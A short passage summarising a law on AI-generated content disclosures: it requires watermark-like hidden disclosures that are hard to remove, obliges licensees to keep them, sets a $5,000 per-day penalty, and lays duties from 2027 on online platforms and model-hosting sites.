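The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add this disclosure, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day in violation counts as a separate violation.

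From 1 January 2027, the amendment will require large online platforms to show users the origin data they find in files and bar them from knowingly removing it. From the same date, sites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't include the required disclosures. This rule applies to open-weight models when they are distributed, but someone who has downloaded a model can still remove its mark.
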